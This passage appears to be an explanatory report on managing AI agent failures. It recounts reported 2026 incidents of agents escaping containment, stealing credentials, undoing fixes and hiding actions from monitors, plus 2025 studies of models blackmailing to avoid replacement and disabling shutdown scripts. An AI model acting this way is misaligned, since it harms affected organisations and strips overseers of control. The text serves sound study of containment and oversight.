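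OpenAI responded too slowly to stop this attack, but a faster response was probably possible. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company failed to act on. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

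The agents also lacked safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Even that reduction may not be enough when many agents run at once. If the share of agents that attack fell from 10% to 0.1%, and they acted independently, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 agents would attack. In July the agents shared their discoveries, so one success could help many other agents.

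### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

After the July incident, OpenAI told its staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to identify a blog post's author without internet access, but it found a way to reach an outside chatbot and sent it a test question and 18 requests for help, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

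Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run still went on for about two and a half hours. The automatic stop had not worked, so staff had to end the run by hand. Unlike in July, most of the exposure time came after detection.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the second halt in three months and that the company expects to need more. In July, OpenAI had paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code.

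In September the company withdrew a capability without replacing it. It could do so because nobody depends on a training run the way patients depend on triage.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses the company's figure for the length of the pause, which counts from the incident, although OpenAI did not announce the wider pause until 25 September. The company planned to start a new run instead of returning the model from the September incident to training.

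OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, on a stored copy of part of the web. The copy existed before the pause, since the model escaped from this "offline world" on 20 September, according to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI has since changed the containment around it. The company had kept a few network connections for purposes such as logging, and when it set agents to attack its defences, they found weaknesses in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

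OpenAI says it fixed what the agents found, but outside confirmation is limited. In an earlier review, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they reported the weakness in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

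In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can stop any research job. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model must get permission for that number before it produces a response. Once a person or a monitoring model orders a stop, Control Room refuses permission. The job can take up to 35 seconds to end because the software stores earlier permissions for a short time.

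CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) repeats The Register's question about how much damage an agent could do in 35 seconds. Hugging Face's log of the July attack contains more than 17,000 events. Spread evenly over three days, that is about two every 35 seconds, or nearly 600 every two and a half hours. Events could come much faster in a burst, and a single action can be enough to publish a secret. Still, most of the time that could be saved is spent deciding to stop the agent. Control Room would have helped little in September if staff had again taken over two hours to order the stop.

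### Harm that cannot be undone

Hugging Face could cancel the passwords and access keys that OpenAI's agents had stolen, because the people who designed them expected some to leak. But the agents had also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and deleting that dataset doesn't remove copies that other people may have made. A headline alongside Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) was about another such leak, of 53 images from ChatGPT users.

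An operator can make some actions reversible by delaying them. Suppose an agent tidies the hospital network's records and wrongly deletes 100 a day, and staff notice after 12 days. If the software hides deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, staff can restore all 1,200. With a 7-day delay, they would lose 500 and could restore only about 700. The delay has to be longer than the total time staff take to detect a failure and decide how to respond, so the operator needs to estimate both times before choosing it.

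Delays don't suit urgent actions, such as paging a doctor. If the model wrongly decides to send a patient home, a delay helps only if someone checks the decision before the patient leaves. The network can require a nurse's approval before the model sends anyone home, but this protects patients only if the nurse has time to examine them and doesn't approve every recommendation out of habit. Where neither a delay nor a check is practical, the agent shouldn't have permission to take the action.

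### Failures without a signal

If a failing model produces the same observations as a healthy one, the divergence D in the formula for detection delay is zero and the delay is infinite. The alarm may still go off, but only by chance.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found out 54 days later, on 11 August, during a review of its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data. Replacing the model on 11 August could not have prevented the access in June.

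In other incidents, there were some signals, but people misread them. OpenAI found that when an agent had reached an outside service but received an unhelpful answer, reviewers had sometimes taken the lack of useful information as a sign that it had not reached the service.

Testing before deployment can miss such faults too. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A hospital can make its tests harder to recognise by using real notes in their usual format. It can also test its monitoring by planting known errors. If staff insert 50 dangerous rankings in a copy of the live system and the monitors catch 40, they know that the monitors miss about a fifth of errors like those, but not how many they miss of the kinds nobody thought to plant.

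Giving people access to a model in stages allows time for hidden faults to appear while few people depend on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI discovered these failures while only some of its own staff were using the model. It paused their access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

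OpenAI has since made such stages more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before its release to customers. The company also measures how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning and its actions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation even to continue a frontier training run. The September incident shows how such documentation can fail. OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, but the first assumption was false.

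Staged access helps only if the fault appears in the early stages. When it doesn't, the best protection is to give the model few permissions and keep detailed logs. OpenAI could find the Australian incident in August because it still had a record of what the agent did in June.

### Copies outside the operator's reach

OpenAI could lock away its research model because it controlled the weights. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can publish a corrected version but can't make people install it. If 10,000 people have downloaded the faulty version and 95% replace it, 500 copies remain, and anyone who wants to exploit the fault will probably keep theirs.

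Open weights can make a user more agile, even though the developer can't correct what it has released. When Hugging Face began analysing the July attack, it sent its logs to commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. No supplier could withdraw or block the model there, and the stolen passwords in the logs stayed inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

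A developer therefore has to do more testing before releasing a model's weights than before offering the same model through its own service. Nobody can withdraw released weights, so a defect in them can do more harm. In the testing formula, raising that harm from 200 to 20,000 lengthens the best test from 4.6 days to 13.8. The developer also has to test the model without its usual harness, since people who download the weights can leave out the filters and the system prompt. Any protection the harness provides, such as the hundredfold reduction OpenAI measured, may disappear.

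The developer can stage access here as well, first offering the model through its own service, where it can still correct faults, and publishing the weights months later. This gives outside users time to find problems, but they won't see what happens when someone retrains the model to remove its safeguards, so the developer has to test that itself. If a version turns out to be dangerous in the wrong hands, the only reliable remedy is not to release it.

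### Models that act against their replacement

People who plan to replace a model normally assume that it will do nothing to prevent this. Several experiments in 2025 tested that assumption. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned that a fictional executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in actual use.

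In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), the non-profit Palisade Research gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown program, in some cases despite explicit instructions not to interfere with it.

Researchers disagree about what these results mean. Critics point out that Anthropic's scenario left the model few other ways to avoid replacement and put the compromising information in front of it, as a story would. A model trained on a lot of fiction may simply have continued the story. This objection only partly fits the finding that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test. One would expect the opposite if the model had only been playing a part, though a model's written reasoning is an uncertain guide to why it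 acts.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined Palisade's test in 2025 and found that the models they tried stopped interfering when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task. They concluded that the interference came from ambiguity about which instruction took priority, not from a drive for self-preservation. Palisade's later results with explicit instructions suggest that ambiguity does not explain every case.

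For an operator, the motive matters less than the result, because a model that disables the off switch to finish a maths problem is as hard to replace as one that does it to survive. The July incident, which took place on real computers, illustrates this. OpenAI's staff removed the agents' unauthorised access early in the month and rebuilt the affected service, which also erased a message board the agents had been using. By 8 July the agents had undone this repair by regaining internet access, and they had set up a new board. OpenAI's evidence suggests that they were looking for answers to their test, and the company doesn't report that any of them tried to avoid replacement.

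The most direct precaution is to keep the means of replacement out of the model's reach. An agent that handles a hospital's email shouldn't be able to edit the settings file that names the current model, delete its own logs or approve its own permissions. Control Room does this by putting the decision in a separate service. If that service fails or is attacked, the software blocks all requests until the service is working again. With the same design in the triage network, a fault in the control service would stop all rankings, so the network would need a fallback that doesn't depend on that service.

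Anthropic has tried to reduce any reason a model might have to resist replacement. In November 2025 it committed to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about later models, without promising to act on them. Its reasons included the shutdown experiments, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

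Storing old weights costs little, and researchers may want them later, but it isn't a fallback because it doesn't keep the model available to customers. It is unknown whether storing them makes a model less likely to resist retirement. It might help if the model resists because it treats retirement as deletion, but not if it resists in order to finish a task.

### How rare these failures are

A defender of agility can argue that such cases are too unusual to affect how most operators prepare, and the record of 2026 partly supports this. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity by its models as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the incidents happened in training or testing, sometimes with safeguards switched off, and a hospital that uses a finished product with few permissions faces a smaller risk. There is no known case of a model blackmailing anyone outside an experiment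 to avoid being replaced.

Less severe incidents were more common. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents. These counts don't give a failure rate because nobody has published the total number of agent runs. They also depend on how hard each company looked. OpenAI found many of its cases only because it reviewed old records after July, so a developer that hasn't done the same may have incidents it doesn't know about.

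AI systems don't have to be advanced agents to cause hidden and irreversible harms. Epic's sepsis model missed most cases for years, and any triage model can send home a patient who then dies. The objection is therefore stronger for very fast attacks and for models that resist replacement than for these ordinary failures.

Rare failures can do more total harm than common ones if each is severe enough. In the exposure-time example, the simpler fallback prevents 700 errors each time the triage model fails. Suppose one failure in 100 instead does as much harm as 100,000 errors before anyone can switch. That adds an average of 1,000 errors per failure, more than the 700 the fallback prevents. A limit on permissions that prevented most of this harm would be worth more than the fallback, although the network would still need the fallback for the other 99 failures.
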